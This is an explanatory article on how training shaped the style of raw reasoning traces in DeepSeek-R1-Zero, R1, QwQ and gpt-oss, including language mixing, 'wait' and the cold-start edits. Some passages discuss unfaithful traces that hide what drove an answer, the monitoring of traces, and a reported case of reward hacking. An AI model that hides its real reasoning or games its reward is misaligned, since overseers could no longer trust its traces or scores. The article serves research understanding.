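# What DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and gpt-oss revealed about the style of raw reasoning traces

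## What a raw reasoning trace is, and which models published theirs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long working text before it answers. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the raw trace. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote an average of over 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students.

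Most people who use reasoning models never see the raw trace. When OpenAI released o1, the model that made the approach famous, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead. Over the following year, the Chinese company DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and eventually OpenAI released models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone could download, and anyone who ran them could read the full trace. Unlike a chatbot's prose, the traces broke off with "wait", went back over finished steps and sometimes switched from English to Chinese partway through. Outsiders could now ask which of these habits grew out of training and which the developers had put there. It is harder to tell whether the hidden traces of the strongest closed models look similar.

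### Trace, summary and answer

A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. The answer meant for the user follows the trace in the same stream, so it depends on the trace, and only a marker separates the two. DeepSeek instructed its first reasoning model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The gpt-oss models sort their messages into named channels, with "analysis" for the trace, "commentary" for calls to outside tools, and "final" for the answer.

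Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a large Chinese open-weight model of 2026, illustrates the division between trace and final answer with an example. A user asks for three random numbers. The trace lists five (473, 921, 235, 215, 222) and includes a plan to give the first three, and the final answer contains only those. When the user then asks for the other two numbers, the model should reply with 215 and 222, which appear only in the earlier trace. This works because Moonshot tells developers to pass old traces back to the model with each new turn. OpenAI and Qwen instead tell developers to drop earlier traces from the conversation when using gpt-oss and QwQ-32B.

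A trace summary is a rewritten and usually shorter version of the raw trace. Another model writes it, and the developer shows it in place of the raw trace. In an invented example, the question is 17 × 24 and the raw trace reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408. Wait, check it the other way. 240 + 168 = 408, ok." The summary reads "Multiplied in parts and confirmed the product", and the final answer is "408". The summary keeps the method but drops the "wait", the "ok" and the clipped grammar, so its style mostly reflects the model that wrote it. Willison made the same distinction in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* when describing ChatGPT's display of o1, which gave details of the reasoning without the raw tokens.

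### Four terms from training

A base model has only been trained to predict the text in a very large collection, not to act as an assistant. DeepSeek's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, and much of its training text was in English and Chinese. The writing habits that later training brings out start in the base model.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example responses. This is the most direct way to set a style. A model trained on examples that use "we" will tend to use it too.

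In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes responses that scored well more likely. The program can compare a mathematics answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. It doesn't check the reasoning trace, but training reinforces the whole response, including the trace. Phrases that tend to accompany right answers therefore become more common, whether or not they helped the model reach those answers.

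Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to make several smaller models from R1. Distillation can also pass on style, so a small distilled model that writes "wait" may be copying the larger model, in which case the word isn't evidence of how the small model would have written without distillation.

### Who released what, and when

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company said it would hide the raw traces from users, partly for competitive advantage, but it published traces from an early version, o1-preview, on a handful of problems. Willison lists a Bash script, a crossword and the pH of a chemical solution among the topics. For a while, those samples were most of what outsiders had.

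Qwen released the first open model in this line, QwQ-32B-Preview, on 27 November 2024 (Willison 2024, *QwQ*). Willison took it to be inspired by o1. Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, describes an experimental model with 32.5 billion parameters.

DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1-Zero and R1. It trained R1-Zero from the base model using only rewards for correct answers and correct format. For R1, it added, among other things, a few thousand example traces in a more readable style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) calls R1 the first "highly capable" reasoning model to give access to its traces, though QwQ-32B-Preview, which also showed its traces, was already out. The paper also notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 made its reasoning readable at the time, although its weights were private.

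Qwen released the full QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *QwQ-32B* that the team presented the model as comparable to R1 at about a twentieth of the size. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* lists both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the model's training.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, with their full chain of thought visible. They are especially relevant to comparisons with closed models because OpenAI says it trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3, whose raw traces it does not show. Open models may not share a single reasoning style, however. In a preliminary comparison on mathematics problems, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3, a later Qwen model, reasons much like R1, while gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

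Some of the leading open-weight models of 2026 still expose their traces. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and then released the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). According to its model card, thinking is always enabled and the model "will return reasoning_content", the field that contains the trace. DeepSeek's V4 series still uses the older format. In thinking mode, the prompt ends with an opening thinking tag, so the model's output begins with the trace, according to the guide DeepSeek supplies with the weights. The card for the August release of V4 Pro refers developers to DeepSeek's scripts for parsing the output.

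Moonshot AI is less definite about Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying in its guide to the hosted service only that the reasoning field "may be returned". A hosted service can withhold or rewrite the trace before it reaches the customer, while someone who runs the weights on their own machine receives every token. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot has also released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

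These models are not far behind closed ones in ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' scores, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Models with similar scores may still produce different traces, but the small gap weakens the objection that open traces come only from weak models.

Raw traces may become harder to obtain. On the same day, DeepSeek published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will approve hosted access and downloads separately and has not named any model it intends to close. If a model were cleared only for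 hosted access, outsiders would see only the text DeepSeek chose to send them.

### Six features of trace style

Trace style is how a trace is written, regardless of how good its reasoning is. Six features cover most of what people have noticed about the style of the open models' traces. All example lines in the table are invented.

| Feature | What to look for | Invented line | Invented contrast |
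|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "I", "we" or no subject at all | "I can factor this." | "Factor this." |
| Register | Chatty or formal wording | "Okay, that's a mess, try again." | "The substitution yields no simplification." |
| Language | One language or several, and whether it matches the prompt | "Both sides are positive, so x = 4." | "两边都是正数, so x = 4." |
| Compression | How much ordinary grammar drops out | "Since n is even, its square is even as well." | "n even → n² even." |
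| Words of hesitation | "Wait", "hmm", "maybe", "alternatively" | "The total is 12." | "The total is 12. Wait, maybe 13?" |
| Addressee | Whether the text talks to the user or about the user | "Here is the short list you wanted." | "The user wants a short list." |

Real traces show several of these at once. Qwen's announcement of QwQ-Max-Preview, another of its reasoning models, includes a trace that begins "Okay, the user wants me to write a future work section". The clause has a chatty opening, uses a first-person pronoun, and refers to the person who sent the request in the third person, as "the user".

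Some of the features are much easier to measure than others. A short program can count "wait" or "we" across thousands of traces and detect Chinese characters. A human reader or another model usually has to judge register and compression, and judges disagree.

The phrase "words of hesitation" describes only vocabulary. Marjanović and colleagues go further, treating "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that R1 is about to reconsider an earlier step. They call the reasoning chains "thoughts" but say they do not assume any likeness to human thoughts.

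### Style, legibility and faithfulness

People often conflate three properties of a trace. The first is style, which can vary without affecting the other two. For example, "I try x = 3" and "we try x = 3" differ in style but are equally easy to follow.

Legibility is how easily a human or another model can follow the trace. Someone used to number theory could easily read the invented line "odd sq ≡ 1 mod 8, three → 3, so 7 out" as saying that an odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so three of them together leave remainder 3, and a number that leaves remainder 7 cannot be the sum of three odd squares. Most other people could not follow it. Legibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. Language mixing, for example, gives a bilingual reader very little trouble.

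A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question accidentally includes the answer key, which gives C. The model's trace goes through the options in clear English, never mentions the key and concludes C. Without the key, the model picks A every time. The trace is legible but unfaithful, since it leaves out the key's effect on the answer. Reading it more closely would not have revealed this, because the evidence came from removing the key.

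OpenAI's o1 announcement treated these two properties as separate. The company hoped to monitor the model's hidden trace for signs of manipulation, "assuming it is faithful and legible", and such monitoring requires both. Most research on open traces concerns style and legibility, and a good result on either doesn't show that the traces are faithful.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers' papers and model cards are often the only source on what a reward was for or where the training examples came from, and outsiders can check only part of what the developers say. DeepSeek, for instance, released R1's weights and described its training but did not release the training data.

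Counts and annotations describe a particular set of traces. If "wait" appears in nine out of ten traces, that is a fact about one model on one set of questions, whatever the developer intended. The count cannot show whether the word came from the base model, the fine-tuning examples or the reward.

Finding a cause requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, as DeepSeek did when it compared training with and without a reward for keeping to a single language. The result of such an experiment is strongest for the model tested, and applying it to a much larger model with a different training recipe is a guess.

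For closed models, the public has mostly seen fragments of reasoning traces, such as a few lines in a system card or research paper, or the o1-preview samples. A fragment proves that a model wrote such a passage at least once, but we can't tell from it how often the model does so. Somebody also chose which fragments to publish, perhaps because they were typical or because they were strange.

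## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote when only its answers were rewarded

R1-Zero is the closest thing outsiders have to a reasoning model whose developer didn't try to shape its prose. DeepSeek trained it directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning, because the team suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The habits in R1-Zero's traces therefore can't have come from example traces that DeepSeek wrote or edited. They could still have come from the base model's training text, the prompt, or the reinforcement learning. Researchers have argued since early 2025 over how much each contributed.

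DeepSeek later revised *DeepSeek-R1* and published it in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement. In April 2025, Marjanović and colleagues could describe the training problems only as reasoning data "from unknown sources". The supplement lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, all in Chinese or English, for a total of about 80,000. The main paper describes 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a pool of roughly 208,000 questions, so the list may not exactly match the problems R1-Zero was trained on.

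### The template and the rewards

DeepSeek put every question into the same short English template, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. DeepSeek says it specified only this structure so that it could watch the model develop without steering the content.

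The template isn't quite stylistically neutral, though. It presents the trace as private thought rather than an explanation for a reader, and a base model continues whatever kind of document it receives. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base mathematics questions without a template, and it tried to answer them less often than any other model they tested. Adding DeepSeek's template made it answer more often. The template therefore affected what the model wrote even before reinforcement learning, but isolating its effect on R1-Zero's later style would require a second training run with a differently worded template.

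DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the reasoning inside its tags. On a mathematics problem, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as a grader because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in large training runs. Neither reward depended on how a trace was worded or which language it was in. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1.

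### How a mixed-language trace earns full marks

R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each training question. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used, compares the responses to one question with each other and converts each reward into an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, G is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A response that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, and training makes its tokens more likely, while a negative advantage makes a response's tokens less likely.

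An invented group of four correctly formatted traces illustrates what this means for style. Two reach the right answer and two don't. In each pair, one trace has 20% of its words in the wrong language. In this example, a right answer earns one point and correct formatting earns another.

| Trace | Final answer | Words in the wrong language | Accuracy | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
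| A | Right | 0% | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | Right | 20% | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | Wrong | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The mean reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a right answer gets (2 − 1.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (1 − 1.5) / 0.5 = −1. Trace B gets the same +1 as trace A, although a fifth of trace B is in the wrong language, and traces C and D both get −1.

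Training can still change how often the model mixes languages. It would increase mixing if mixed traces were right more often, say 55% of the time against 50% for single-language traces, and reduce it if mixing led to mistakes. The same goes for pronouns, grammar and the word "wait".

GRPO includes one term that can preserve a model's style, a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty slowed changes in R1-Zero's prose but didn't require it to stay close to the original base model's.

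### How the traces read

DeepSeek reports in its supplement that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person when solving problems, whereas R1 used "I" more often, but gives no counts. The most famous excerpt from an R1-Zero trace, though, contains "we", "let's" and "I" within a few lines. The preference for "we" probably came from the base model, since mathematicians conventionally write proofs and worked solutions that way, but DeepSeek doesn't explain it.

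DeepSeek notes that outside the reasoning trace, in the part meant for the user, R1-Zero wrote only the final answer. This fits its training, which did not reward explanations.

DeepSeek also names poor readability as a problem but doesn't define it. When the company reused R1-Zero's traces, it filtered them for repetition and mixed languages, which hints at what it meant. The main paper says R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same trace, and attributes this to the base model's bilingual training text.

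DeepSeek hasn't said how often R1-Zero mixed languages, and no figure or table in the supplement measures it. The only curve of language consistency is for a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and then trained further. In *readability and language mixing issues*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, the user unakar reported testing many samples and finding the output "quite normal". Another user replied that they did see mixing. Neither gave numbers. Language mixing, one of the best-known features of R1-Zero, may therefore have affected only a small share of its traces.

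### Counting "wait"

DeepSeek counted how often R1-Zero used ten "reflective" words over the course of training. Three experts chose the words, which were "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their total count rose 5- to 7-fold. The use of "wait" rose more suddenly. It was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

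DeepSeek illustrated the change with a trace from partway through training. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again to get a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and starts over. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink, and called it an aha moment for the researchers too.

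The excerpt is weaker evidence of rethinking than its fame suggests. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, although DeepSeek cut some lines. The new attempt starts by squaring both sides, like the old one, and the excerpt ends before the answer. So it shows how the model wrote when it reconsidered, but not whether reconsidering fixed anything.

Longer responses could also account for the 5- to 7-fold rise, since DeepSeek reported total counts and R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training. Liu and colleagues ran the base model and R1-Zero on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The average correct response was 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, and the average incorrect one was 1,039 and 8,206, so both were about eight times as long. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different questions,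 but on these figures the ten words as a group became no more frequent per page. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long argument.

Longer responses alone can't explain the rise of "wait", which was almost absent at first. Its surge coincided with an increase in the maximum response length, which DeepSeek raised from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200. DeepSeek reports that response length and accuracy both jumped at that point. A trace that hits the limit is cut off before its answer and earns no accuracy reward, so before step 8,200 training discouraged the longest traces whatever they contained. Under the new limit, some of them could finish and succeed. If those traces also backtracked the most, the new limit would have caused part of the surge, but not all of it, because "wait" had begun to appear thousands of steps earlier.

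Even the growth in length may be partly due to the training formula. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyzed divides the update for each response by the number of tokens in it. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000, each token of the longer answer receives a quarter of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with both versions of the formula. With the divisions removed, responses still grew longer as rewards rose, but less wildly, and wrong answers were much shorter. The formula in DeepSeek's revised paper doesn't show a division by length, so this bias may not have affected R1-Zero.

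### What the base model already wrote

According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero developed its reflective style through reinforcement learning, without being taught it. The main objection is that the base model already wrote this way.

Several groups had raised the objection about other models, mostly small Qwen ones. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that one attempt to reproduce R1-Zero found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before training had made any difference. In another, by Xie and colleagues, the model learned to correct itself in complex ways but never adopted the "Wait, wait" tone, so a model can evidently correct a mistake without announcing it in a human-sounding voice.

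Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base itself, using DeepSeek's template. One response to a question about Pascal's triangle includes the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Another says "Aha!" on spotting an identity. They counted a passage as self-reflection only if it matched a list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, also judged it to be self-reflection. By that test, the base model produced what they call a "decent amount" of self-reflection.

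This is good evidence that reinforcement learning didn't create the style. It is weaker evidence about the word "wait", which Liu and colleagues left off their list because it produced too many false matches. Their examples show that the base model could use "wait" the way R1-Zero later did, but not how often it did so. DeepSeek's chart suggests that it was rare. The two findings are compatible, since a base model can use a word very rarely and then use it often once training favors the responses that contain it.

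DeepSeek states in the supplement that it trained its base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add machine-written text. It acknowledges that some of those web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have gained knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek also concludes that V3-Base had seen many reasoning traces, because its training data included so much mathematics and code.

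The OpenAI text in the collection does not show that R1-Zero copied o1. The supplement gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI announced o1 and published its handful of sample traces, so that text would have been mostly ordinary chatbot answers. Those answers are an unlikely source for "Wait, wait. Wait.", though they may well have influenced how V3-Base sets out a solution.

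### Whether answer-only training can introduce the word

Reinforcement learning rarely seems to add "wait" to a model's writing when the base model almost never uses it, which is evidence against the idea that training invents the word because it helps. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 training runs of this kind, each applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens in 17 of the runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

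In base models that already wrote "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on the word's frequency depended on the training recipe. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage, which makes it possible to trace that frequency through training. The word was almost absent after the main pretraining and rose to about 4 per thousand tokens in a later stage whose data included thinking traces. The developers' reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell slightly.

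They also deliberately trained a small Qwen model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model came to write it 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear once in over three million tokens. Rewarding right answers clearly creates no built-in preference for "wait" and can either increase its use or eliminate it.

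Applied to R1-Zero, these results suggest that "wait" came from the base model and that something in DeepSeek's training recipe made it more frequent. This is an extrapolation, because Kou and colleagues didn't test R1-Zero. Their runs used mathematics in English and models of up to 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. In one exception, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from a single "wait" in 434,190 tokens to 0.29 per thousand, mostly in real corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in that base model because of its pretraining data. The same thing may have happened on a much larger scale in R1-Zero, which rarely used "wait" at the start of its training.

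DeepSeek's position is stronger than the phrase "aha moment" suggests. Its supplement says that pretraining enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and improve the good ones, which is close to what its critics argue. DeepSeek can fairly claim that rewarding right answers turned a rare way of writing into a regular one, with no examples to imitate and no instruction to reflect. Liu and colleagues support this claim, having found self-reflection more often in R1-Zero than in its base model. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

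It's less clear that the reflective wording caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question in a set and compared those that contained self-reflection with those that didn't. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. They point out that reflection might still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, an effect that comparing finished responses can't detect.

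For R1-Zero, DeepSeek has published only total counts of the words on its ten-word list, not rates per thousand tokens. The rate of "wait" at each stage of training, starting with the base model, would settle much of what remains in dispute. Kou and colleagues tracked the rate of the same ten words in OLMo-3 and found that it nearly doubled during reinforcement learning, from 13.7 to 25.8 per thousand tokens.

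## How DeepSeek rewrote the traces for R1

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used R1-Zero mainly as a source of traces to edit. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand edited traces, which it called cold-start data, and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote most of a set of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model on that set and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Each of these four steps affected how the traces read.

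The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions a "readable pattern" and human annotators who refined the data, but doesn't mention the first person. DeepSeek didn't describe the editing in detail until that September, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For the eight months in between, nothing in its paper suggested that the company had chosen R1's chatty "I".

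### Editing a few thousand traces

DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to a relatively high 1.0, so the attempts varied. Programs then discarded responses with wrong final answers. For mathematics, a software library compared expressions, so that x(x + 1) and x² + x would count as the same answer. Other rules removed traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

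Human annotators rewrote traces in "a more natural, human conversational style". DeepSeek gave a language model the originals and rewrites as examples and had it rewrite more traces the same way, and people then checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, also refined the wording. Its instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question", so DeepSeek evidently expected the filter to miss some traces in the wrong language.

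DeepSeek doesn't show a trace before and after rewriting, so the following example is invented. R1-Zero might write "We need n² ≡ 1 mod 8. 所以 n odd. Check n = 3: 9 ≡ 1." The edited version might read "I need to find when n² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8. So n has to be odd. Let me check that with n = 3. That gives 9, which leaves 1, so it works." The edit keeps the mathematics but changes "we" to "I", translates the Chinese, and turns the terse notes into full, conversational sentences.

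DeepSeek says it preferred cold-start traces that begin by making sense of the problem and continue with detailed reasoning, including reflection and verification, all in the first person and in one language. DeepSeek therefore selected for reflection, which R1-Zero already did. According to the January paper, the team also explored prompting models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification.

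For very simple sums, DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote both the trace and the answer, imitating two worked examples. DeepSeek wanted to keep these responses short, and the examples contain no hesitation, but both use "I". One begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4."

DeepSeek also had to expand the final answers, because R1-Zero gave only the bare result. It had DeepSeek-V3 turn each trace into a worked solution, with instructions to add no new reasoning steps and to "Avoid colloquial language". Because DeepSeek asked for a conversational trace and a formal answer, the contrast between them in R1's output was at least partly a design decision. That contrast can make the trace look like a private draft.

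### A reward for keeping to one language

Clean examples didn't solve the language problem. During the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek again saw traces that mixed languages, particularly when the training questions involved several languages. It therefore added a language consistency reward:

R_language = (words in the trace that are in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

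A trace entirely in the target language earns a language reward of 1, and one with a fifth of its words in another language earns 0.8. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others and used it in both rounds of reinforcement learning.

The effect is easiest to see in the invented group of four traces from R1-Zero's training, in which language made no difference to the advantages. The figures below are calculated from DeepSeek's formulas, not measured during R1's training.

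| Trace | Final answer | Words in the wrong language | Accuracy + format | Language reward | Total reward | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0% | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1 | +1.18 |
| B | Right | 20% | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | +1 | +0.78 |
| C | Wrong | 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 | −0.78 |
| D | Wrong | 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1 | −1.18 |

The mean reward is now 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.51, so trace A gets (3.0 − 2.4) / 0.51, or about +1.18. Trace B is still correct and training still makes it more likely, but only two-thirds as strongly. Correctness remains the bigger influence in this group.

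But when all four answers are right, language alone decides the advantages. Suppose two of the traces keep to one language and two have 20% of their words in another. The rewards are 3.0, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.8, with a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now discourages two correct traces as strongly as it discouraged the wrong answers in the original example. Without the language reward, all four would have scored the same, and training would not have favored any of them.

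The size of the language gap barely matters in such a group. If the mixed traces had only 1% of their words in the wrong language, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the gap. Liu and colleagues proposed a modified formula that drops this division, which would make the advantages in the 20% example only +0.1 and −0.1. As a model improves, it gets every attempt right on more questions, so language can determine the advantages in a growing share of its training groups.

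The same arithmetic applies when every answer is wrong. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide* that a model learns nothing from a reward for correct answers when all its guesses fail. With the language reward added, it does learn something, but only about language, because training makes wrong answers in one language more likely and wrong answers in two languages less likely.

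The language reward can at most cancel the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer whose trace is entirely in the wrong language gets 1 for accuracy, 1 for format and 0 for language. A wrong answer whose trace is entirely in the target language gets the same total of 2, from format and language.

The reward directly affects only one of the six features of trace style. The invented line "n even → n² even" would get the full score for English, as would a page of incomprehensible English. The formula also gives no special weight to pronouns or words of hesitation, so R1's "I" and "hmm" must have come from somewhere else.

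### What the language reward cost

DeepSeek tested the reward's effect by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rather than R1 itself, with and without the reward. It had made this 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1-style examples. The training curves cover about 5,000 steps.

The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on the AIME was about the same either way, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward. The chart of language consistency starts at 0.86, so even the model trained without the reward apparently kept most of its words in the target language.

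The gradual decline in language consistency is the more informative result. The 7B model had learned from the same cold-start data as R1, according to the supplement, or from the set of 800,000 examples, according to DeepSeek's section on distilling its smaller models. DeepSeek had filtered both collections for mixed languages. The model still became less consistent during further reinforcement learning, so clean examples alone don't seem to keep a model to one language.

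The small loss on coding problems suggests that mixing languages may sometimes help, which later experiments examined more directly. But it's only weak evidence about R1, which has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the model DeepSeek tested. The loss caused by the reward could grow or shrink with model size. DeepSeek also reports the loss only as a gap between two curves, on one of two benchmarks.

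The blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* says that the push for language consistency in DeepSeek's move from R1-Zero to R1 "actually harmed final model performance", citing a paper by Kambhampati and colleagues. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because DeepSeek never trained a full-size R1 without the language-consistency reward. The final R1 also scored higher than R1-Zero on most of the mathematics and coding tests that DeepSeek reported for both.

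### The 800,000 examples

After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the model to write a new set of reasoning traces, sampling several responses per question and keeping only the correct ones. Despite the cold-start data and the language reward, the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained.

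A filter like this can set a model's style even if nobody rewrites the text. If a model writes both short and long paragraphs and is trained on only the short ones, it will write short ones more often. One of the printed examples, a trace about building a small dictionary program, illustrates the rule on code. The trace contains several lines of Python as plain text, while the final answer puts the same program in a formatted block, so DeepSeek seems to have screened out the formatting rather than the code.

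The other 200,000 or so examples covered general tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used for DeepSeek-V3. It prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before the answer for some tasks, but left the trace out for a greeting such as "hello".

DeepSeek gave the model a written style guide for these traces. It asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone that felt "natural and engaging", and no markdown formatting such as headings, bold type or lists. Above all, the trace was to begin by considering the user, including their situation and any needs the request left unstated. Annotators then checked the results for accuracy.

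DeepSeek's sample from this part of the data follows the guide. The user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace begins "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem", followed by a "Hmm" and some reasoning about what the ending implies, then a choice of theme and rhyme scheme. It refers to the user in the third person and is written in plain paragraphs.

The attention to the user in that trace came from DeepSeek's instructions, though a reader might take it as a sign that the model had developed considerate habits during training. DeepSeek calls these "artificial reasoning traces" and says they help the model notice format constraints and work out what the user intends. That benefit may well be real, but DeepSeek doesn't report a test that isolates it.

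The guide covered only a small share of the text. The table below gives DeepSeek's counts and each domain's share of all tokens, calculated from those counts.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

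General examples made up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its tokens. R1's style on mathematics problems therefore probably comes more from the cold-start data, which shaped the model that wrote the 600,000 reasoning traces, while its style in ordinary conversation comes more from the style guide.

### Rewards for helpful answers and safe traces

In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness to the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. It used 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Separate neural networks, trained on responses that DeepSeek had ranked, gave the scores for both.

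The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, which DeepSeek calls the "summary". DeepSeek wanted to judge how useful the response was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. Making a trace sound friendlier or more thoughtful therefore could not directly raise the helpfulness score.

It could still change indirectly, since training would reinforce any way of reasoning that led to higher-scoring answers. DeepSeek also found that the helpfulness reward could damage the model's reasoning. In one training run, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems from Codeforces fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, meaning the model exploited flaws in the scoring.

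DeepSeek applied its harmlessness reward model to the trace as well as the answer, to catch risky, biased or harmful content. On dangerous topics, R1's training therefore directly favored traces that this model rated harmless. An R1 trace that reads as harmless is weaker evidence about R1 than it would be if the safety reward had not covered the trace. OpenAI later chose not to put such direct pressure on gpt-oss's traces.

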